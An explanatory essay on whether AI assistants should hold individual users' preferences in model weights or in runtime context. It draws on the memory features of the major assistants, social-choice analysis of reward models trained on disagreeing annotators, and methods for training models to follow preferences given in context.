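# Personalising AI systems: whether individual preferences belong in model weights or in runtime context

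## What personalisation is and where a model can hold it

Personalisation means making an AI model's behaviour depend on which person it is serving. A developer can adapt a model to each person through its weights or its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is everything the model reads when it produces an answer, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents the surrounding software adds. The choice between them affects what an assistant costs to run, how quickly it can be corrected, who can see what the system holds about a person, and how its makers can test it for safety.

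Suppose two users, Anna and Ben, both type, "How do I make banana bread?" Anna wants brief answers in metric units and has a nut allergy. Ben wants long explanations in imperial units and can eat anything.

### One request, two routes

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the tokens in its context to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

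Suppose first that Anna and Ben use a shared model, with one set of weights for everybody, and that the service keeps a short file of notes on each of them. Anna's file reads: "Prefers short answers. Use metric units. Allergic to nuts." When she asks for a banana bread recipe, the software looks up her account, puts the notes in front of her question and sends the whole text to the model. The notes change the probabilities of the words in the answer. "Walnuts", a common ingredient in banana bread, becomes unlikely, and "grams" becomes likelier than "ounces". Anna gets 250 g of flour, an oven at 180°C and four short steps. Ben's question is sent with his own notes, and he gets 9 ounces of flour, an oven at 350°F, a handful of walnuts and three paragraphs on why overripe bananas make a moister loaf. The weights are the same for both requests, and neither request changes them. If Anna deletes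 the line about nuts from her file, her next recipe may well contain them.

Now suppose there are no notes. Some weeks earlier, the service collected examples of answers that suited Anna and used them for further training. Changing the entire model would have meant storing a full copy for every customer, so the service trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen original. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The service did the same for Ben. When Anna's question arrives, the software loads her adapter alongside the shared weights and sends the question with nothing added. The model gives a short answer in metric units because Anna's adapter changes its computation.

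Whether the model leaves out the walnuts depends on her training examples. If two hundred of them were short and used metric units but only two mentioned nuts, the training had plenty of evidence about her style and very little about her allergy. The adapter has no readable entry for the allergy that anyone could check. If the allergy later turns out to be a misdiagnosis, the service has to train the adapter again.

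Let $x$ be the question, $y$ an answer and $\theta$ the shared weights. With notes $c_{\text{Anna}}$ added to the input, the model draws its answer from $p_\theta(y \mid x, c_{\text{Anna}})$. With an adapter $\Delta_{\text{Anna}}$ added to the weights, it draws from $p_{\theta + \Delta_{\text{Anna}}}(y \mid x)$. A service could also use both, with an adapter for her style and a note for her allergy.

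### What training does before anyone asks

Developers begin with pretraining. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage, including that banana bread often contains walnuts and that walnuts are dangerous to some people. Fine-tuning is any further training of a trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset that developers have chosen for a purpose, such as examples of good answers.

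Developers then commonly train the model on human comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these marks to score answers, and the developers adjust the assistant's weights until its answers score higher. If Anna and Ben both do this work, they will often mark opposite answers, but an ordinary reward model combines their marks into a single score for each answer.

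Training gives the shared model a default, which is the length, units and ingredients Anna would get if the model had no notes about her. It also gives the model some ability to act on notes. Researchers call a learned rule for turning an input into a response a policy, and a rule such as "be brief if this user wants brevity" is a context-conditional policy. Notes work only as well as that rule does. For example, an assistant that had never learned to connect "allergic to nuts" with a list of ingredients would suggest walnuts even if Anna's notes mentioned her allergy.

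A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long history of chats and emails soon exceeds that limit. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a store outside the model and adds only the items relevant to the request to the context. When Ben asks about banana bread, a search of his ten years of email might add only the message in which he complained about a dry loaf.

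### Facts, preferences, habits and values

People use the word "personalisation" for several kinds of information, which differ in who can verify them and how much harm a mistake can do. For example, a user named Anna might have a nut allergy and want brief answers. The allergy is a fact, whether or not she mentions it. A doctor can check it, and an assistant that gets it wrong may put her in hospital. Her wish for brief answers is a stated preference. She is the authority on it, and if the assistant gets it wrong, she has to scroll more.

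An inferred habit is a pattern that software draws from someone's behaviour without being told, such as that Ben bakes on Sundays. It can be wrong in ways the person never sees. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's announcement of its personalised assistant (Woodward, 2026), gives the example of a man who appears in hundreds of photographs at a golf course. The photographs suggest that he loves golf, when he actually goes because he loves his son.

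Values are what a person thinks matters and would defend on reflection. Ben may want long explanations because he dislikes taking anyone's word for things. If so, knowing this would help a model answer his questions about a contract or medical treatment, where a note about recipe length would not help much.

The companies' categories do not match these. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of ChatGPT's memory, lists three forms of preference: instructions about how to respond, personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, illustrated by living near San Francisco. But living near San Francisco is a fact, and it affects an answer only with a further assumption, such as that the person wants restaurants nearby. "I'm vegetarian" could express a taste, a habit or a moral conviction, and these call for different advice if the user asks about eating fish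 on holiday.

Facts and stated preferences usually fit in a sentence, so they are easy to store as notes. Habits are spread across many small events, and people often struggle to put their values into words. If personal weights have an advantage anywhere, it is probably with habits and values.

### How the main assistants personalise in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. By OpenAI's account, the system added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip in July. The notes also went out of date, so a user who had returned from Singapore could still get recommendations for restaurants there. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and compiles useful details without waiting for a request. The company kept the list because dreaming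 was not good enough to work alone.

The June 2026 redesign made dreaming the foundation of the whole system. The new version revises entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to start offering them the feature.

Dreaming produces context, and OpenAI describes its purpose as supplying "the freshest, most relevant context" to each conversation. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the material the software can draw on, including past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. The software searches this material when doing so is likely to improve a response, and it can use what it finds to refine a web search. If Anna asks for a restaurant, for example, it could take her diet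 into account when searching the web.

In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, its adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. ChatGPT still falls short on more than a quarter of the preference test, and the score does not show whether the relevant note never reached the context or the model failed to act on it. Better retrieval would fix the first problem, and better training would fix the second.

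Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's memory as a list of topics, each a piece of text that the user can open and edit. The system adds to the list during a chat, whereas an older version wrote a summary every 24 hours. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old conversations, which it does by retrieval. Claude stores health and other sensitive topics only if the user opts in, so it would remember Anna's liking for grams from one chat to the next but would probably leave out her allergy until she changed the setting.

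In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence as a beta for paying US subscribers, who can connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to the Gemini assistant. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives Gemini 3's context window, the most it can read at once, as 1 million tokens, and notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google's remedy, "context packing", combines retrieval with condensing. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches recent emails for the booking and looks up past restaurant reservations, and the system assembles the relevant pieces for the model to read.

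Woodward, a Google vice president, explains the division between weights and context with an example from a tyre shop, where he asked Gemini for his minivan's number plate and it found the number in one of his photographs. He writes that Google trains its systems to locate the number on request, but does not "train our systems to learn your license plate number". The weights therefore hold the skill of finding the number, which itself stays outside them.

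None of these three companies describes training separate weights for individual users, and none explicitly rules it out. They probably don't do it, though this is an inference. Google says that Personal Intelligence works with every model in Gemini's menu, which would be odd if the personalisation were stored in one model's weights. Anthropic lets users export Claude's memory to other companies' assistants, which works for text but would not work for an adapter.

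Some of what users type reaches the shared weights. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while a setting named "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Google trains on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to answer the prompts. Woodward says Google first filters or obscures personal data in the conversations, and does not train directly on the inbox or the photo library. This training changes the one model that everybody uses, so it might make Gemini better at finding number plates in general, but it does not give Anna a model of her own.

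### The argument for context

The practice of these companies fits an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. People want different answers to the same question, so no single fixed behaviour suits everyone.
2. A person's preferences change, sometimes within a day, and many of them are private.
3. A shared model can learn, once for all its users, to act on preferences that appear in its context.
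4. Changing the weights for each user adds cost and risk that supplying the same information as context would avoid.
5. Developers should therefore train the shared model in the general skill of using preferences, and supply each person's own preferences at runtime.

Hardly anyone disputes that people differ, but some preferences change more than others. Ben may want a short answer while he is standing at the stove, but his taste for explanations could last for decades, and so could Anna's allergy. The longer a preference or a fact about a user stays true, the weaker the argument for keeping it out of the weights because it might change.

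The claim that a shared model can learn to use preferences is empirical, and a score of 71.3% only partly establishes it, though a rise of 16 points in a year is encouraging. The premise about cost and risk compares personal weights with context, so showing that personal weights have drawbacks is not enough. Context has drawbacks too, because the model has to process Anna's notes again for every request and a stored history creates its own safety problems.

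The argument also assumes that a preference can be put into the context. Someone who cannot say what they like can still supply ten past answers that they liked, and the software can give those to the model as examples. That leaves a much narrower disagreement about how much of what makes an answer right for a particular person will fit in the context, and whether a model can use it there as well as it could after training on it.

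Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described an extreme version of the context approach. At an event in May 2025, an audience member asked him whether customising models was a stopgap. According to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Altman said the "platonic ideal" was "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". The context would hold every conversation, book and email of a person's life and grow as the life went on. "The model never retrains, the weights never customize," he said. This goes further than the numbered argument, under which developers can retrain the shared model as often as they like. Altman added that "we can't get there today", and a trillion tokens is a million times the window that Google reported for Gemini 3. Until that changes, software has to choose which small part of a person's records the model reads, and the quality of that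 choice limits how good the assistant can be.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related case on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* in April 2026. The host asked whether companies should use their own reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to fit a model to their tasks. Pachocki agreed that this can be an efficient use of data, but said that prompting the model with examples and instructions is "a much more data efficient way of learning", according to the transcript in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. He expected learning in context to get much better and was unsure whether these companies should copy the laboratories' training methods.

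Later the host raised continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release. Pachocki replied that OpenAI was already building it, and that the excitement over GPT-3 had been about a model that could learn in context. He was answering a question about companies, which often have large data sets and well-defined tasks. The point about data applies even more to Anna, who has three preferences and no data set. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the answer, since one model for everyone is much simpler to run than hundreds of millions of variants.

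Other laboratories are taking the opposite approach. One of them, Engram, describes its models as "always training", in a line the host reads out in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Gwern's essay *Guardian Angels* (2025) proposes models that keep adapting to one person's values and preferences.

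## What a shared model learns from people who disagree

A model can treat Anna differently from Ben only if something about her enters the computation, whether her preferences are stored in an adapter or in a note. Suppose the service keeps neither, and both of them type "How do I make banana bread?" The model draws its answer from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The weights $\theta$ are the same for both requests, and so is the input $x$, which includes the developer's instructions as well as the question. Each possible answer is therefore as likely for Anna as for Ben. Anna may still get a shorter recipe, but only because the model picks tokens partly at random.

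More training cannot fix this. However well trained, the model is still a function of its input, so it gives identical inputs the same probabilities. Even if the training data had included all of Anna's emails, and the model could state her allergy when given her name, nothing in the input would connect this question with her.

### The value of knowing who is asking

How much this costs depends on how far people's best answers differ. For a given request, the value of knowing the user is

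$$V = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_a r(a,u)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_u\big[r(a,u)\big].$$

Here $u$ is a user, $a$ is a possible answer, and $r(a,u)$ is how good that answer is for that user. $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over everyone who sends the request, and $\max_a$ is the value of the best available answer. The left-hand term is the average when the service knows who is asking and gives each person their own best answer. The right-hand term is the average when everyone gets the same answer, the one with the highest average.

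$V$ is never negative, because each user's own best answer is at least as good for them as the common one. It is zero when one answer is best, or tied for best, for every user. This is probably true of "What is 7 times 8?", provided users don't care how the model phrases "56".

People can also differ a good deal without $V$ rising above zero. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), a paper on training personalised agents, proves a version of the result for two options. If $z_u$ is the probability that user $u$ prefers the first option, the gain from knowing the user is

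$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\,|z_u - \tfrac12|\,\big] - \big|\,\mathbb{E}_u[z_u] - \tfrac12\,\big|.$$

Personalising answers improves on giving everyone the same one only when users' disagreement changes which answer is best. If half the users prefer the first option with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the gain from personalising is 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the gain is zero because the first option is the better choice for all of them.

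$V$ is also an upper bound, because it assumes that the service knows exactly what each person wants and that the model acts on this without error. It does not depend on where the service keeps the information, so a perfect adapter would achieve the same gain as a perfect note. The formula supports the premise that no fixed behaviour suits everyone, but it gives no reason to prefer context over weights.

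### How comparisons become one score

A model without information about its users needs a default, and developers seldom observe $r(a,u)$ directly. They mostly have human comparisons, which a reward model usually turns into scores by means of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. This gives each answer $a$ a score $\hat u(a)$ and assumes that people choose $a$ over $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)} + e^{\hat u(b)}} = \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big),$$

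where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The user does not appear in this formula. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the person is, the day of the week, the criterion the person was applying, and passing lapses of judgement. The formula cannot separate these, and a 51 to 49 split between two firm camps looks the same as a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the standard procedure as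 treating differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given such data, the procedure ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

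The reason is fairly simple. Training stops when no small change to a score would improve the fit. For the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, that happens when

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) \quad \text{for every answer } a,$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the actual share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side is the total of the win rates that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the total it really achieves. Now add one half to each side, as if every answer also tied with itself. The left side becomes the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every answer, so a higher score always goes with a higher total of wins. (The published proof also covers a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a unique solution exists.)

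Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how training combines people's judgements, trace the matching of predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. They also show that this result does not carry over to real reward models, which have to score answers they have never seen and so cannot set each score freely. Borda count is therefore only an approximation for a working reward model. When the score is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can even rank one answer below another that every annotator thought worse.

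### Terse, balanced or detailed

Suppose a model can give terse, balanced or detailed answers, and 51% of its users rank them in that order, while the other 49% rank balanced first, detailed second and terse last. Each user values their first choice at 10, their second at 6 and their third at 0.

| Answer | Share preferring it to terse | To balanced | To detailed | Sum | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
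| Terse | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 5.10 |
| Balanced | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 | 7.96 |
| Detailed | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 | 2.94 |

The balanced answer gets the highest Borda score, although most users rank the terse answer first. The terse answer therefore beats each of the others head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to select such an option. Here it does so because nobody ranks the balanced answer last.

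With terse set at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.71 for balanced and −0.80 for detailed. These scores imply that 67% of people prefer balanced to terse and 82% prefer balanced to detailed. The actual figures are 49% and 100%. Each prediction is off by 18 percentage points, but the fit requires only that the predicted and actual shares for balanced have the same total, and both pairs add up to 1.49.

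Balanced is also the right default by average utility, so the procedure has chosen well here. Knowing which group a user belongs to would raise the average from 7.96 to 10, so $V$ is 2.04. All of that gain would go to the 51% majority, who would go from 6 to 10, because the other 49% already get their favourite. Varying the answer at random does not help, because a model that gave terse and balanced answers equally often would average 6.53.

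The result in the table depends on which answers the annotators compare. If they never see a detailed answer, terse wins by 51 to 49, even though detailed would not have become the default either way. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which adding near-copies of one answer to the comparisons can change the scores of the others. This matters for language models because they readily produce many paraphrases of the same reply.

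People can also gain under this rule by lying about their rankings. If the 51% claim to rank balanced last, the sums become 1.02 for terse, 0.98 for balanced and 1.00 for detailed, so terse wins.

Many prominent projects clean their data before training by reducing each split vote to a single label for the majority's choice, according to the same survey. This amounts to using a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Terse wins two, balanced one and detailed none, so the same people would now get terse answers, with an average utility of 5.10. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that trains directly on the pairwise preferences without a reward model, would also produce terse answers in its basic form. With these rankings, any rule that picks a single answer gives at least one group its second choice or worse.

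### What the votes leave out

Comparisons record which answer a person preferred, but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer answer X, valuing it at 6 and answer Y at 5. The other 40% strongly prefer Y, valuing it at 10 and X at 0. The average value is 3.6 for X and 7.0 for Y. But X wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and the trained model will tend to favour X.

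If the intensities are swapped, the 60% value X at 10 and Y at 0, and the 40% value Y at 6 and X at 5. X now averages 8.0 and Y averages 2.4, so X is the better default. The votes are still 60 to 40 and the gap in scores is still 0.41. An algorithm given only the votes must produce the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited comparisons.

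Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the assistant to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

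In the version where Y is the better default, knowing each user would raise the average to 7.6. That is only 0.6 more than giving everyone Y, so $V$ is small. But a model trained on the votes gives everyone X, which averages 3.6. Personalisation would improve on that by 4.0, although switching everyone to Y would achieve 3.4 of the gain without it. A test that compares a personalised assistant with an ordinary one can therefore overstate the value of knowing the user, because part of the improvement may come from correcting a poor default.

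Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the order learned from comparisons matches the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. This condition might roughly hold when people judge whether a recipe is clear, but it fails when one group likes long answers and another dislikes them. People also choose inconsistently, and somewhat more consistently when they care more, so vote shares reflect a little of how strongly they feel. However, Halpern and colleagues show that two populations with different average utilities can still produce identical vote shares, unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the strength of the preference.

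### Keeping the disagreement

A modest improvement is to detect where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful, but they removed the labels showing which criterion applied. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time. Training on the harmlessness half reduced this to 3.7%, but left the model no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both halves gave a rate of 25.1% on the jailbreaks.

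The new models gave wide ranges of scores to answers on which the two criteria conflicted. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of the range, the best version ranked the harmful reply higher only 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This makes the default more cautious. A wide range can indicate that people disagree about walnuts, but not which side Anna is on.

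Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, go further and keep several reward models, each with a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the terse and balanced case, one reward model for each group, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, would be pairwise calibrated. They prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time, each trained on the errors that remain.

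On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the annotators' splits better than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. That baseline is fairly weak, because it predicts 100 to 0 even where people split 60 to 40. One of the datasets used scores from other models in place of human annotators. Still, the result suggests that a few viewpoints account for much of the disagreement in this kind of data.

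Each reward model can then train its own version of the assistant. The service could show answers from all of them, pick a version that matches a preference the user has stated, or draw one at random according to the weights. Drawing at random keeps answers varied across the population but serves individuals poorly. In the terse and balanced case, it would average about 6.5, against 7.96 for giving everyone the balanced answer. Only matching the version to the user gains any of $V$, which requires the service to know something about the user when the request arrives.

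The researchers nevertheless argue for storing viewpoints in weights, citing evidence that models told in their context to adopt a particular group's perspective often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. This is a real weakness of using context, though speaking for a whole group is harder than following one person's request for brevity.

Anonymous votes also cannot reveal who holds which view. Suppose people compare terse, balanced and detailed answers two at a time, and split evenly on every pair. Half of them might rank terse over balanced over detailed and half the reverse, so that balanced is nobody's favourite. The same vote shares could also come from half ranking balanced over terse over detailed and half the reverse, which would make balanced the favourite of half of them.

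Collecting more information from each person helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out the mixture of types in the population, but one is not. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose, which partly indicates how strongly they feel. But existing data contain few comparisons per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* gives the example of a set of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

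Disagreement between users can help a model learn when it knows which user made each choice. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies a learner that is told which user is asking each time. It describes every answer using the same set of features for all users, and every user by a list of numbers for how much that person cares about each feature. Kang proves that learning is efficient only if users are diverse enough that, between them, they care about every combination of features that could change which answer is best. If nobody cares about tone, for instance, users' choices carry no information about how answers differ in tone.

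If the condition holds, a simple learner's total shortfall, relative to always giving each user their best answer, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Otherwise, the shortfall of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. The proof assumes a finite set of users and a clear gap between each user's best and next-best answers, and Kang tested the result only in simulations. In one, with ten artificial users, nearly all the mistakes came early in a run of 400,000 rounds. Kang also notes that experiments with real preference data have given mixed results, and that methods without personalisation often do as well.

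Each user's list of numbers is hard to classify as either weights or context. Training sets the numbers, as it would an adapter, but the software has to look them up for the person asking, as it would a note.

### Reading the user from the request

One might object that a shared model could adapt without notes about each user, because two people rarely send identical inputs. Anna might type "banana bread recipe, grams pls, quick", while Ben writes three sentences about how his last loaf came out dry. The model could learn that people who write like Anna tend to want short answers.

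This is true, and it narrows the practical reach of the shared-function argument. But the clues are in the input, so the argument itself stands. If the wording gives a clue $s$ about the user, the best average that a shared model can reach is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,u) \mid s\big]\Big],$$

which lies between the value of the best single answer and the value of knowing the user exactly. Where it lies depends on how reliable the clue is. In the terse and balanced case, suppose the wording identifies a user's group correctly 80% of the time, whichever group that is. Acting on it raises the average from 7.96 to about 8.61, roughly a third of the possible gain. A clue that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because a terse answer is so bad for the people who did not want one that the model should still give everyone the balanced answer.

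Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *UXBench Pro*, a test built from the logs of a Chinese assistant. They gave 19 AI judges pairs of responses and had them predict which the user had preferred, with and without a short profile of that user. The profile made all 19 judges more accurate when the responses differed in style, by 10.7 percentage points on average. It did not help overall when the responses differed in how well they recognised the user's current state or underlying need. The judges seem to have been able to infer what people needed well enough from the conversation, but not how they liked their answers. Whether someone wants a terse or a balanced answer is a matter of style, so the objection looks weakest here.

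Hong and colleagues also had assistants answer with and without the profile. An automated judge preferred the answer written with the profile 50.2% of the time without an earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time with one. So the profile was at best neutral, and it did more harm when the conversation had already supplied better evidence. The profiles were crude, listing age, region, schooling and the price of the user's device, and a note such as "prefers short answers" would probably have done better. The study also did not test how much a model can infer from a single request. Earlier turns of a conversation are a form of context, so their usefulness is a point in favour of using context.

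The objection does establish that a service need not store everything its model should act on. Some preferences show in the way people write, and a model can learn once, for all its users, to respond to them. But it can't infer every relevant fact from the wording. If Anna asks how to make banana bread and doesn't mention her nut allergy, the model can't tell from her writing style that it should leave out the walnuts.

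## Training a model to follow preferences given in context

A note can supply information that a request leaves out, such as Anna's nut allergy, but it helps only if the model has learned to use notes.

Training could teach a model to be brief whenever its context includes a user's preference for brief answers, instead of teaching it that one particular user, Anna, prefers them. The general rule helps anyone whose context includes that preference, including people who sign up after training has finished. The fact about Anna helps only her, and it becomes wrong if she changes her mind, while the rule stays correct.

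The argument for putting preferences in context still depends on training. Anna's preference no longer has to be in the weights, but a learned policy of following preferences given in context does, and not every model has one.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, wanted to describe a user's values in the system message, the instructions that software places before a conversation. Proprietary models could adapt to such descriptions, but the open models they tried could not. They attributed this to developers training the open models with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so that nothing in training depended on the message's content. Reward models have the same weakness. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found that adding a user's raw history to the input made ordinary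 reward models less accurate because they had learned to score answers from the question alone.

### The recipe

A developer can teach the general rule as follows:

1. Take a request, such as "How do I make banana bread?"
2. Pair it with several different notes, such as "prefers short answers", "wants to know the reasons for each step" and "allergic to nuts".
3. For each pairing, find or generate an answer that suits the note, and adjust the weights to make that answer more likely when the note is present.
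4. Repeat this over many requests and many kinds of note.
5. After training, leave the weights alone and put a new user's note in the context.

Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the information about the user, and $r(x,y,c)$ a score for how well the answer $y$ suits both. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\big[r(x,y,c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,c)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x,c)\big)\Big].$$

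The left-hand term is the average score of the model's answers over all requests and users. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from $p_0$, the model before this training. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving, which discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. Ordinary preference training has the same form without $c$. Anna enters the formula only through $c$, and all users share the same $\theta$.

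The formula also indicates when a model will learn to use its notes. The incentive to learn comes from the value of knowing the user, which was 2.04 in the earlier example of terse, balanced and detailed answers. If every user in the training data had wanted balanced answers, that value would have been zero, and the model would have lost nothing by ignoring the notes. A model trained with one generic system message is in roughly the same position.

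When the same request appears in training with opposite notes, the model can only choose the right answer by using the notes. Without such pairs, it could rely on the topic instead. Suppose all the training users who liked short answers asked about cooking, and all those who liked long answers asked about law. The model could score perfectly by giving short answers about cooking and long answers about law, but it would fail when Ben, who likes long answers, asked for a recipe.

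### Finding enough preferences to train on

Few people have written down what they want from an assistant and then rated hundreds of answers by how well they fit that description, so researchers have mostly used language models to make up the users, the answers or both.

Lee and colleagues' experiment is dated and used a small model, but it follows the method closely. They took about 66,000 requests from existing datasets. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three different system messages describing what a user valued, and an answer to suit each message. They trained Janus, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the resulting 197,000 examples, then tested it on 921 combinations of a request and a new system message. Human evaluators judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 66.4% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of Mistral 7B Instruct, a conventionally trained version of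 the same base model, in 75.2%.

To find out what caused the improvement, Lee and colleagues trained other versions of the model and had GPT-4 Turbo score them from 1 to 5. A version trained on generally helpful answers with one default message scored 3.87. Training on the varied answers without their messages raised the score to 4.01, and adding the messages raised it to 4.17. About half of the gain came from learning to connect answers with stated preferences, and the rest from the answers themselves. Janus's score also fell only slightly when the researchers removed the messages at test time, which suggests that the scores partly measure general quality.

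Developers can also reuse comparisons that people have already made. These usually record which answer won but not why, so *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to supply reasons. For each pair, the model wrote a one-sentence description, or persona, of someone who would prefer the winning answer and another of someone who would prefer the losing one. In one example, a user asks whether brownies would be all right for a school cake drive. The winning answer is a simple yes, which suits someone who likes directness, while the losing answer adds advice about packaging, which suits someone practical. When GPT-4o used personas from the best open model to choose between answers, it picked the intended one 91% of the time.

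The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to produce the winning answer when given the matching persona, a method they call persona tailoring. They compared it with a model trained on the same data without personas, and gave both models personas at test time. The persona-trained model did better overall in 8 of 10 tests. For personas derived from winning answers, an AI judge found its responses better personalised 40% of the time and the other model's 32% of the time, averaged over the tests, with the rest tied. For personas derived from losing answers, the figures were 46% and 27%. The larger gap for losing answers would make sense if ordinary training already makes models default to majority preferences, because people with unusual preferences would then gain the most from a model that can follow preferences given in context.

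Balepur and colleagues trained only on the winning answers, because the losing ones were worse on average. Each request therefore appeared with only one persona, so the method seems to work even without pairing each request with several opposing personas.

### Learning from a handful of choices

Both of these methods assume someone can put the preference into words. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) deals with people who can only show what they like. In few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), the context is a short list $D_u$ of choices that user $u$ has made between pairs of answers. For example, the user might have chosen an answer suggesting a museum trip with the children over one suggesting a bar crawl.

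Each training step picks a user, puts some of that user's choices in the context and holds back another. Let $y_w$ be the answer the user chose in the comparison held back, and $y_l$ the one the user rejected. Training minimises

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x, D_u)}{p_0(y_w \mid x, D_u)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x, D_u)}{p_0(y_l \mid x, D_u)}.$$

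The quantity $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the chosen answer, and the loss is smallest when the shift reaches a fixed target. Each update changes the shared weights. After training on many users, the weights contain a general method for guessing a person's next choice from earlier ones, which is why Singh and colleagues describe the approach as meta-learning, or learning to learn. In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) had already trained a single policy on histories of feedback in a similar way, but demonstrated it only on a simple choice problem.

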